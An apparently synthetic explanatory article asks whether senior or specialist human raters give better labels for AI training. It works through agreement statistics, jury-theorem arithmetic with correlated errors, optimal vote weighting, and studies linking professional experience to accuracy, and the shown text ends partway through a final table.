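# Does rater seniority or specialisation improve human labels for AI training?

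## What label quality and rater expertise mean

Developers of AI systems pay people to judge data, for example by marking a photographed mole as benign or malignant, or by picking the better of two chatbot answers. Each judgement is a label, and the person who makes it is a rater. Some raters are crowd workers, whom companies recruit online without requiring professional training in the subject. Others are practising physicians, lawyers or physicists, whose time costs several times as much per hour. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore buy far fewer labels from senior specialists than from crowd workers.

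Developers use human labels in several ways. The oldest is to train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into categories. Developers also collect preference data, which record which of two model answers a rater judged better. They train a reward model on these data, then use its scores for new answers to train another model. Specialists write grading criteria, or rubrics, which developers use both to teach models and to evaluate them (*Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, Advisor Perspectives, 2026). People also supply the official answers in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. One wrong example among a classifier's many thousands may do little harm, but a wrong line in a rubric distorts every score that depends on it, and a wrong benchmark answer causes correct responses to be marked wrong.

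### What developers pay for

In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI models, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to Bloomberg figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. The market has grown fast. Mercor, which recruits professionals and sells their work to AI laboratories, was paying out more than $1 million a day in February 2026, Gold reported in CNN's *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. By August it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

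*Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, in Dagens PS, reports pay ranges that Mercor compiled from job sites: $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks, and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. Mercor has an interest in advertising high pay, and some of the specialist pay is for writing clinical cases and legal questions hard enough to make a model fail, rather than for labelling. Still, the ranges give a sense of how many labels a developer gives up by hiring specialists. If each rater finishes ten labels an hour, $1,500 buys 100 labels from specialists at $150 an hour, or 750 from other raters at $20 an hour, enough to label the same 100 items seven times each.

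Hourly rates are a poor guide to which raters to hire, because they depend heavily on what the raters could earn elsewhere. One physician in the Dagens PS report says Mercor pays about as much as a doctor's salary. A Tagalog speaker is surely a better judge of Tagalog than a US physician, but the platform Outlier advertises up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines and up to $180 for US physicians, according to an essay by Julián Posada of Yale University that Infobae summarises in *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

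### Four things that "expert" can mean

Job advertisements for "experts" conflate at least four attributes. Seniority is rank or years of practice in a profession. Specialisation is training or regular practice in the narrow subject of the items being labelled. A formal qualification is a degree, licence or certificate, which shows that its holder met an examining body's requirements at some point. Task skill is measured accuracy on the labelling task itself, whatever the rater's credentials.

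Seniority, formal qualifications and specialisation don't always go together. A retired judge has seniority and a law degree but may never have handled a software licence. A paralegal who has read software licences every day for two years has the specialisation but neither the seniority nor the degree. Only a test on clauses that limit liability would show how well either of them marks such clauses.

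Gold's report centres on Alice Chiao, a physician with 20 years in the field who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades AI answers through Mercor. When Chiao grades an answer about a child's fever, her seniority, qualification and specialisation are all relevant. If the next answer concerns the dosing of a rare cancer drug, she is just as senior and qualified, but the question is outside her specialisation. In both cases, her skill at the grading task is separate from these three attributes. Chiao says the advantage of experience is a "gut feeling" that comes from sitting with a patient and looking them in the eye, which she can't do in a labelling task.

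Recruiters can see a rater's seniority, specialisation and qualifications on a CV, but they need a test to measure task skill. One way to test it is with gold items, which have known answers and are mixed into the rater's work. None of these four traits guarantees calibration, the match between a rater's stated confidence and actual accuracy.

The "experts" and "novices" that studies compare often differ in several of these respects at once. If consultants with twenty years in a subspecialty label scans better than medical students, the cause may be their experience, their specialisation, or selection, since people who were bad at reading scans may have gone into other branches of medicine.

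### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is how often a rater's labels match a reference standard, which may be a later outcome, a laboratory test or a panel's decision. Developers rarely have a reference standard for every item, because if they did they wouldn't need to buy labels. Labelling teams therefore usually measure agreement, which is how often raters match one another. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten North American researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Seven of the ten calculated agreement. Most of those who managed projects aimed for high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it, but conceded that it doesn't guarantee correct labels.

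Raw agreement misleads when one label is much commoner than the other. Suppose two physicians each read the same 100 chatbot answers and mark them harmful or fine:

| | Physician B: harmful | Physician B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician A: harmful** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Physician A: fine** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100. But each of them calls 90% of answers fine, so they would agree often even if neither read a word. By chance alone both would say "fine" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and "harmful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that the raters could have achieved beyond chance:

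κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that the raters disagree systematically. If half the answers had been harmful, with the same ten disagreements split evenly, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. On a scale from 1977, the first pair of physicians would count as "moderate" and the second as "substantial", although both pairs disagree on one answer in ten. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, notes that researchers dispute such fixed thresholds and that kappa is hard to compare across tasks with different mixes of labels. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it can also handle missing data and ordered categories, where confusing "mild" with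 "severe" should count as a larger disagreement than confusing "mild" with "moderate".

For scores on a numerical scale, researchers more often report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Suppose several physicians score answers for safety from 0 to 10. The scores vary partly because some answers are safer than others, partly because some physicians score more harshly, and partly from noise. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from differences between the answers. Medical researchers often treat a value above 0.75 as strong.

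An ICC is easy to misread because it comes in several versions. In some versions, a rater who ranks the answers correctly but scores each one two points too low does not reduce the ICC. Some versions measure the reliability of a single rater, and others measure the reliability of a panel's average, which is more reliable than any one member. A high ICC for the average of ten specialists therefore does not mean that a developer who hires one of them will get equally reliable scores.

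Neither kappa nor the ICC measures whether the labels are right. In the example of the 100 chatbot answers, if the two physicians are right whenever they agree, their average accuracy is 95%, because exactly one of them is right on each of the ten disputed answers. If instead both learned a dosing guideline that has since changed, and 15 of the 85 answers they both passed recommend a dangerous dose, their average accuracy drops to 80%. Kappa stays the same because every cell of the table is unchanged. If the developer trained the pair until they agreed on everything, kappa would rise to 1, but all 15 dangerous answers could still pass.

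If two raters disagree on 10% of the items, their average accuracy cannot exceed 95%. But even perfect agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because raters can make the same mistakes. This matters when comparing senior with junior raters, since people who went through the same training tend to share its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Higher agreement among specialists could mean that they know more, or that they all read the same outdated textbook.

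Low agreement is ambiguous too, and better raters cure only some of its causes. Harvey and colleagues sort the faults in labels into five groups:

- error, where the rater did not follow the instructions, often through fatigue or a shortcut such as judging by keywords
- ambiguity, where the instructions leave the answer open
- impossibility, where the item itself lacks the information
- subjectivity, where the answer depends on the rater's values or beliefs
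- identity, where the rater is the wrong person to ask, as when a language model supplies labels that should record human preferences.

Neither a specialist nor a crowd worker can make a diagnosis from a blurred photograph. When instructions are vague, specialists may follow professional convention, which helps if they all share the same convention and it is the one the developer wants. Ignorance of the subject has no clear place in the list, even though developers pay specialists to avoid it.

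Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers mistook widespread disagreement for rater error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when the instructions or the data were more likely at fault. Showing raters the same item again some weeks later could help separate carelessness from a real difference in values. By one count that Harvey and colleagues cite, only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive report such a check.

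### Three kinds of task

Whether "better labels" has a clear meaning depends on where the reference standard comes from.

Some tasks have an answer that anyone can check, even if the check takes time or money. Examples are whether a program passes its tests, whether a forecast comes true, and whether a biopsy shows that a mole was malignant. The boundary of this group is not perfectly sharp, since a pathologist still has to read the biopsy. Checkable tasks allow a fair comparison of consultants, students and crowd workers because none of them wrote the answers used for scoring, so specialists can score lower than the others.

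In other tasks, a panel of specialists defines the answer because no laboratory test can establish it, such as whether a chatbot's advice was clinically appropriate or how severe a patient's depression looks from a transcript. Researchers collect labels from several specialists and either take the majority or use adjudication, in which the specialists discuss their disagreements or another rater settles them. Harvey and colleagues point out that researchers often treat these "gold labels" as the truth, although the truth may be unknown or contested.

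This arrangement is circular because the specialists' labels define the correct answers, so other raters can match the specialists but cannot outscore them. For example, the panel might mislabel ten of 100 yes-or-no items because of its members' shared training. A specialist with the same training who repeats those ten mistakes and makes no others would score 100%, despite a true accuracy of 90%. A crowd worker who labels 95 items correctly, including those ten, would score only 85%, because the ten correct answers would count as errors along with the five real ones. The study would rank the specialist above the more accurate crowd worker, and researchers could not detect the mistake from its data.

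How much this circularity matters depends on what the label is supposed to capture. If a developer wants to know whether most cardiologists would endorse a treatment plan, a panel of cardiologists is the right standard. The circularity does harm when the panel stands in for a fact, such as whether the treatment works. A study against a panel can still show whether cheaper raters reproduce specialists' judgments, which developers often want to know, but it cannot show that those judgments are right. Researchers can reduce the circularity by scoring each panel member against only the other members, so that nobody's own vote counts in their favour, but the members still share the same training. Comparing the panel's labels with later outcomes on at least some of the items is a stronger check.

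In preference tasks, raters judge which of two answers is better, funnier or more helpful, and there may be no single correct choice. Harvey and colleagues note that even agreement between raters is not necessarily meaningful on these tasks. Mercor encountered this problem when it hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics that would make a model funnier. Its chief executive told Gold that people differ over what is funny, and that the company needed people who knew how humour varies from place to place. The comedians were specialists, but not everyone shared their taste. The first step in such a task is to decide whose preference the label should record, and if the product is for the general public, a specialist may be the wrong person to ask.

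Real labelling jobs often mix the three. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a child's fever, and a rater has to choose between two replies. The rater can check whether the quoted dose matches the one printed on the medicine. A panel of paediatricians should judge whether it is prudent to wait a day before seeing a doctor, but the parent is a better judge of whether the reply is clear and reassuring. If the rater records only one overall choice, the developer cannot tell which of these judgements it rests on, or whether it needed a physician. A rubric that scores the dose, the advice and the tone separately lets the developer send each part to a different rater.

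## Probability theory: one better rater or several ordinary ones

If seven ordinary labels cost the same as one from a specialist, a developer needs to know whether the extra votes make up for the lower skill. Probability theory gives an exact answer when a label has two possible values, such as benign or malignant, and one of them is correct. But the developer has to know how accurate each rater is and how often the raters make the same mistakes.

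### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. It assumes that every rater has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, and that the raters' errors are independent, so one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority vote is more accurate than a single rater, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If p is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

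Take three raters who are each 75% accurate. All three are right on 0.75³ = 42.2% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42.2%, so the majority is right on 84.4%. For any odd number of raters n, the accuracy of the majority is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. Five raters reach 89.6% and seven reach 92.9%. Five ordinary raters are therefore about as good as one specialist who is 90% accurate.

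Suppose an ordinary label costs $2 and a specialist's costs $15 (both prices are invented). Having five ordinary raters label each of 1,000 items costs $10,000 and leaves about 104 wrong labels. One specialist costs $15,000 and leaves 100, while seven ordinary raters cost $14,000 and leave 71. On these assumptions, the specialist is worth hiring only below about $10 a label, five times the ordinary rate.

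The result is very different if the ordinary raters are weaker. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives a formula for trading numbers against skill. Under that formula, it takes about 40 raters who are 60% accurate to match five who are 75% accurate. At $2 a label, 40 raters cost $80 an item, which makes the specialist a bargain. The number of votes needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the raters' margin over a coin toss, which is 25 points for the better group and 10 for the weaker one.

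### When raters make the same mistakes

Real raters rarely make independent errors, even if they never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared influences that push people towards the same answer, including evidence, concepts, methods, and even noise or heat in the room. Raters who have all learned that melanomas are dark will tend to miss the rare melanoma that has no pigment.

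Suppose, again with invented figures, that ordinary raters are right 85% of the time on 85% of the items, and only 18.3% of the time on the other 15%, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is still 75%, so a test of each rater alone would give the same score as before. The panels do worse:

| Number of raters | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, 15% misleading items |
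|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 83.4% |
| 7 | 92.9% | 84.3% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | levels off at 85% |

A majority vote of five raters is right 97.3% of the time on the normal items but only 4.6% of the time on the misleading ones, where a single rater is right 18.3% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on the misleading items because it favours whatever answer most people believe. As more raters are added, accuracy approaches 100% on the normal items and zero on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy approaches the share of items that are not misleading.

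A hard item doesn't necessarily mislead raters. If the raters were right 60% of the time on the difficult 15%, a large enough panel would still get nearly all of those items right. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that shared causes of error set a minimum error rate for a panel only if they can make its members do worse than chance.

This is why Condorcet's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this tension as fundamental. If the developer pools all the items, the raters are comfortably better than chance, but their errors are correlated. Separating normal from misleading items makes the errors independent within each group, but the raters are worse than chance on the misleading items.

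Copying does similar damage. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group whose members are each 60% accurate when they think for themselves, but who copy the same leader, also 60% accurate, a fifth of the time. The copied votes then decide the outcome, which reduces the majority's accuracy to 60%. By the same reasoning, a large panel of 75% accurate raters is no more accurate than a single one if each copies a 75% accurate leader more than a third of the time. The leader could also be a website or chatbot that all the raters consult.

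A common rule of thumb converts n correlated raters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, in *Psychometrika*, gives the formula for a decision-maker combining experts' estimates, so it is only approximate for majority votes. In the example with misleading items, ρ is about 0.30. Five raters are then equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 3.3.

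Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to three sets of questions about what follows from a short text. Each question had 100 human labels. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set. These figures are probably too high, because Kohli drew the ten from the pooled labels without tracking individual raters, and scored them against the majority of the same 100 people, which is circular.

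Nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were equivalent to only about two independent votes on the same questions. On the main set, when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

### Which errors a vote removes

Whether to buy more raters or better ones depends on where the errors come from. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break a label down in the way that survey researchers break down an answer to a questionnaire. In their basic model, the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t depends on

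μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the true answer. (This ρᵢ has nothing to do with the correlation ρ above.)

The term σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise, such as a lapse of attention late in a shift. A vote among several people removes most of it, and so would asking one careful person twice. The term ρᵢ is a rater's stable tendency, which includes lack of expertise and habitual strictness. Asking the same rater again doesn't remove it, but other raters can outvote that rater if their tendencies differ. A developer can also reduce it by hiring someone who knows the subject.

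Item difficulty, βⱼ, affects everyone who rates the item, so extra votes may not help. A specialist helps only if the item is difficult because raters lack the knowledge to judge it. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues add another term, δᵢⱼ, for raters who interpret the same item differently but are each consistent in their interpretation. Voting among these raters selects the most common interpretation, which may not be the one the developer wants.

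They tested the model on 500 language questions with four raters each. Errors varied more from item to item than from rater to rater, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale. But an error here meant disagreeing with the panel's own consensus, so this test was circular too. When Chew and colleagues instead counted an error wherever raters later rejected their own explanation, the pattern reversed, with standard deviations of 0.05 for items and 1.19 for raters.

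The estimate of momentary noise is even weaker, because it comes from scoring each label in two ways rather than from two labelling sessions. The study had only four raters, and its model included no measure of their expertise, so it is better evidence that these sources of error exist than of how large they are.

### What a specialist can add

If errors are independent and ordinary raters are right more often than chance, enough of them can match any specialist who is less than perfect. The strongest theoretical argument for paying specialists comes from misleading items. In the example above, a panel of ordinary raters can't exceed 85% accuracy, however large it is, so a single specialist who is 90% accurate on both kinds of item beats it.

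The argument depends on the specialist being right where ordinary raters go wrong, and a higher average does not guarantee that. A specialist who scores 95% on the normal items but shares the ordinary raters' 18.3% on the misleading ones averages 83.5%. That is well above a single ordinary rater's 75%, but five ordinary raters together do as well. A developer deciding whether to pay for specialists should therefore test them on items that ordinary raters confidently get wrong.

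Specialists can share blind spots too. Five specialists who are each 90% accurate would reach 99.1% by majority vote if their errors were independent. Suppose instead that each is 97% accurate on 92% of items but only 10% accurate on the other 8%, where their training misleads them. Each is still about 90% accurate overall, but their majority vote is only 92.0% accurate. At a hypothetical price of $15 a label, the four extra specialists would cost $60 more per item and raise accuracy by two percentage points.

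Someone with different training could be a better hire than a fifth specialist, even if they are less accurate individually. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar 1992 result by Ladha, that if one group tends to be right where another is wrong, the majority can become more accurate even when some voters are poorly informed.

### How much a better rater's vote should count

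A developer who hires both kinds of rater has to decide how to combine their votes. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and it follows from Bayes' theorem in a few steps.

Suppose that a mole is as likely to be malignant as benign before anyone votes, and that errors are independent. A rater with accuracy p votes "malignant" with probability p if the mole is malignant and 1 − p if it is benign. A vote for "malignant" therefore multiplies the odds of malignancy by p/(1 − p), and a vote for "benign" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each vote then adds or subtracts

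w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the best label is "malignant" if the total is positive. The weight depends only on the rater's own accuracy, whoever else is on the panel.

| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight, with a 75% rater as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.2 |

A 90% rater deserves exactly the weight of two 75% raters, because the odds of being right are 9 to 1 for the 90% rater and 3 to 1 for each 75% rater, and 3 × 3 = 9. Two 75% raters who agree on an item are therefore right 90% of the time, just like the specialist. But they agree on only 62.5% of items, and when they disagree, their votes don't help the developer choose a label. The weight measures only how far to trust votes already cast on one item, which is why it took five 75% raters to match the specialist's accuracy across all items.

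Adding two 75% raters to a 90% specialist therefore does not improve accuracy, because together they can only tie with the specialist. A third 75% rater raises accuracy to 92.8%, because the three can overrule the specialist when all three agree.

Giving every rater an equal vote can waste a specialist's skill. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, take two people who are 90% accurate and three who are 60% accurate. Either of the more accurate two alone is right 90.0% of the time, but a simple majority of all five is right only 87.7% of the time. Optimal weights raise this to 92.7% by following the more accurate two when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. With three people who are 70%, 60% and 55% accurate, the best rule is to follow only the most accurate one.

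It is less clear how much the weights matter in larger panels. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that, under certain assumptions about how skill is distributed, following the single best expert is optimal far more often than following a simple majority, especially in large panels. But Grofman and colleagues cite unpublished work suggesting that optimal weights improve little on a simple majority in large groups. Both can be true, because a simple majority may almost never be the best rule and still be only a fraction of a percentage point less accurate than the best one.

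The formula can also go wrong when one label is rare. If only 10% of chatbot answers are harmful, a rater who marks every answer "fine" is 90% accurate and would get the same weight as two 75% raters combined, even though the votes contain no information. The developer needs separate accuracy figures for harmful and harmless answers, and has to include the starting odds of harm, here 1 to 9, in the sum. With those odds, a single "harmful" vote from a rater who is 90% accurate on both kinds of answer raises the probability of harm only to 50%.

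Shared errors are harder to correct. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping raters whose errors go together and treating each group as a single voter. In the example with misleading items, the five ordinary raters are 83.4% accurate as a group, so together they would get the weight of about one and a half independent 75% raters instead of five. This stops a developer from trusting them too much but doesn't supply the knowledge they lack. In Kohli's panel of nine language models, standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the models' errors were independent, even when the weights were set using the correct answers.

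### What the theory takes as given

These results do not apply to preference tasks without a correct answer, because raters then have no accuracy to put into the formulas. Even when there is a correct answer, the formulas take a rater's accuracy, p, as an input. The 75% and 90% used here are invented, and the algebra does not show that a rater with a medical degree or twenty years of practice would reach the higher figure. Only experiments in which specialists and other raters label the same items can supply real numbers.

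A developer also cannot tell from agreement alone whether raters share their errors. In the example with misleading items, a flawless specialist would agree with the majority of a large panel of ordinary raters on 85% of items, and an ordinary rater, who is right only 75% of the time, would agree with that majority on 84.5%. Methods that estimate accuracy without known answers usually start from agreement between raters, so here they would show almost no difference between the specialist and the ordinary rater.

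## Studies of professionals: does accuracy grow with experience?

Developers who pay extra for senior raters assume that accuracy grows with years of practice. Researchers have tested this on working professionals for decades, mostly by scoring their diagnoses, treatment choices or forecasts against known answers. Little of this work involved labels for AI, but the judgements resemble those that raters make.

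### Mental health clinicians

The largest body of evidence concerns psychologists and other counsellors. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies that measured the experience of 4,607 clinicians and the accuracy of their judgements, such as diagnoses and forecasts of how patients would fare. More experienced clinicians were more accurate than less experienced ones, on average by 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12). The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individuals vary.

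The gap in accuracy between more and less experienced clinicians is very small. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, the two curves overlap by about 95%. A randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Spengler and colleagues describe the effect as an increase of almost 13% in accuracy, which is a relative increase rather than 13 percentage points. The figure fits a standard conversion of d = 0.12 into success rates of about 47% for less experienced clinicians and 53% for more experienced ones, a difference of six points, or about 13% of 47. These rates illustrate the size of the effect and are not necessarily the accuracy of any clinician in the studies.

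The 75 studies date from 1970 to 1996, and training has changed since then. A conference poster, *Experience in Clinical Judgment* (2014), repeated the analysis for studies from 1997 to 2010, with 6,685 clinicians, and found an effect size of d = 0.16. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.26, so the more experienced of two clinicians would be more accurate 51% to 57% of the time.

If less experienced clinicians labelled 75% of items correctly, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points (both figures are invented), an effect of 0.12 would mean that more experienced clinicians labelled 76.2% correctly. The optimal voting rule would then give a more experienced clinician's vote about 6% more weight, which would hardly justify a developer paying twice as much for it.

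### Years in practice and outdated knowledge

For physicians, the evidence up to 2004 is worse than flat. Choudhry and colleagues (2005), in *Systematic review*, collected English-language studies that related physicians' age or years since graduation to their medical knowledge or the quality of their care. They found 62 evaluations:

| Performance as years in practice increase | Evaluations |
|---|---|
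| Worse on every outcome | 32 |
| Worse on some outcomes, no association on others | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| No association | 13 |
| Better on some outcomes, no association on others | 1 |
| Better on every outcome | 1 |

The pattern barely changed when Choudhry and colleagues kept only the studies with the most objective outcome measures. But counting studies doesn't show how large the declines were, and the researchers may have missed some studies because medical databases have no reliable search term for a physician's experience.

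Years since graduation measure both how long a physician has practised and how long ago the physician trained. Someone who graduated in 1970 may read symptoms very well and still prescribe what the textbooks of 1970 recommended. If researchers score care by whether it follows current guidelines, that physician scores badly because of outdated knowledge. Such a score doesn't show that the physician's judgement has decayed, which would mean misreading patients even when the physician knows the current guideline.

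Putting the current guideline in the labelling instructions may be enough to correct outdated knowledge, and a short test will show which raters haven't learned it. Neither step helps much when a rater misreads the evidence. Adding more raters and taking a vote may not correct outdated knowledge, because senior physicians of similar age could outvote the one who has kept up to date.

### Reputation among peers

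Recruiters who can't measure skill often rely on reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested reputation directly in *Expert Status and Performance*. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for a total of 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each, and then each privately scored all the others from 0 to 10 on how well they would do in a test of facts from their field. A person's status was the average of the scores they received.

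Burgman and colleagues drew the test's five to ten questions from sources such as unpublished experimental results. Participants first answered privately, then saw one another's estimates, discussed them and answered again.

People with more years of experience tended to have higher status. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across the workshops, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Status did not reliably predict accuracy. The correlation between status and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, with positive values meaning that higher-status people were more accurate. None of these correlations with accuracy was statistically significant.

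These workshops were too small to rule out a modest link. In a group of 20, a correlation has to exceed 0.44 to be significant, and the correlation in one workshop of that size fell just short. Higher-status people tended to be more accurate in four of the six workshops in the first round and five in the second. The pooled correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.19 in the first round and 0.18 in the second, both just short of significance. Even if that link is real, status accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

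With so few questions, each person's score also depends partly on luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Burgman and colleagues do not report the direct correlation between years of experience and accuracy. They infer that experience is a poor guide to accuracy because experience is linked to status, which is only weakly linked to accuracy.

They also found that the group's average answer was usually at least as good as that of its most highly regarded member. This comparison favours the group, because it uses the group's answers from after discussion but the individual's from before.

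Later studies looked for a link between experience and accuracy with more people or more questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at one site. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise had an important correlation with accuracy in any of five subjects, though two subjects had only one question each. The 13 people peers had recommended as experts seemed slightly more accurate than the six recommended as novices, but the two groups' accuracy overlapped too much to be sure. The most accurate participants had joined without a peer recommendation.

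In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career psychologists, estimated how likely each of 25 published findings was to hold up when other scientists repeated the study. Most measures of background and experience had no clear link with accuracy. However, people who had taken more courses in statistics or quantitative methods were more accurate, as were those who scored higher on a numeracy test.

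Participants who scored higher on a quiz about statistics and research practice also tended to forecast more accurately, though the link was significant only for forecasts made after group discussion. For those forecasts, 2.8 more correct answers out of 22 (one standard deviation) went with an error about 0.017 lower, on a measure that ranged from 0.123 to 0.236 across participants. Wintle and colleagues tested many possible predictors on only 25 people, so some of these links may be due to chance. Still, the knowledge that seemed to help was the kind the task required, and a quiz can measure it before anyone is hired.

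### Qualification against years of work

The study closest to a labelling job is Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*. In it, 481 German healthcare professionals marked whether each of 30 photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, the softening of skin that stays wet for too long. Their average accuracy was 79.3%.

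Kücking and colleagues then used regression to separate the effects of several attributes that tend to go together:

| Attribute | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Estimated effect, other attributes held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant formal qualification | 73.2% | 85.0% | 8.3 points |
| More than five years of work | 73.1% | 80.4% | 0.1 points per year (not significant) |
| Has ever focused on wound care | 75.8% | 82.2% | 0.2 points (not significant) |

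Accuracy was also 1.5 points higher for each additional step of self-confidence on a ten-point scale. The advantage of people who had focused on wound care almost disappears in the last column, probably because they were more likely to be qualified and confident.

The result for years of work is less conclusive than it looks. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3 points a year, so twenty years of work could mean anything from a loss of two points to a gain of six. The regression also assumes that each year of work has the same effect, and the staff had worked for 19 years on average. If people learn a lot in their first five years and little afterwards, the regression will largely miss that early gain. The raw gap of seven points between newer and longer-serving staff is consistent with this pattern.

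The result for qualification is also open to doubt, because some of the 8.3-point advantage may reflect shared training. The wound experts who selected the photographs and supplied the official answers were certified by a German wound-care association, and participants counted as qualified if they were certified by the same association or were dermatologists, including trainees. This circularity affects any standard set by a panel. The experts also kept only photographs on which they all agreed, so the qualified staff's advantage could be larger or smaller on contested wounds, which a developer would most want a specialist to judge.

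### When experience teaches

Experience clearly helps in some occupations. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out which. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in professional intuition, while Klein had studied its successes, for example among firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that skilled intuition develops only when the situation contains cues that reliably indicate the answer and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them.

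Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests turned positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers took them through specific cases, the nurses identified a range of warning signs, some of which weren't in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it.

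The second condition usually depends on feedback. Weather forecasters put their names to their forecasts and see within days whether they were right, so Burgman and colleagues treat them as a special case whose judgement improves with experience. Kahneman and Klein point out that even weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Many other professionals get very little feedback. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) note in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was correct, because the patient doesn't come back, sees another doctor or has a condition that remains unexplained.

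Professionals can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his hunches appear correct.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that expertise depends on the task as well as the person. He reviewed the evidence and found expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, accountants, physicists and chess masters, but poor performance among clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. For example, an auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less reliable on signs of fraud.

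Clinical psychologists are on the second list, so Spengler and colleagues' d of 0.12 comes from a field where people have unusually little chance to learn from experience. That makes it a poor estimate for software engineers, whose mistakes often show up when the program runs.

### Which labelling jobs meet the conditions

Applied to labelling, the two conditions suggest asking what professionals have learned from their ordinary work about the exact judgement the developer wants. The answers below are predictions from the theory, and experiments could prove them wrong.

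| Labelling job | Feedback in the professional's ordinary work | Likely value of long experience |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the bug in a program | The program runs or fails, often within minutes | High |
| Marking photographed moles as malignant or benign | Laboratory results, but mostly for moles that looked suspicious enough to remove | High for suspicious moles, less certain for harmless-looking ones |
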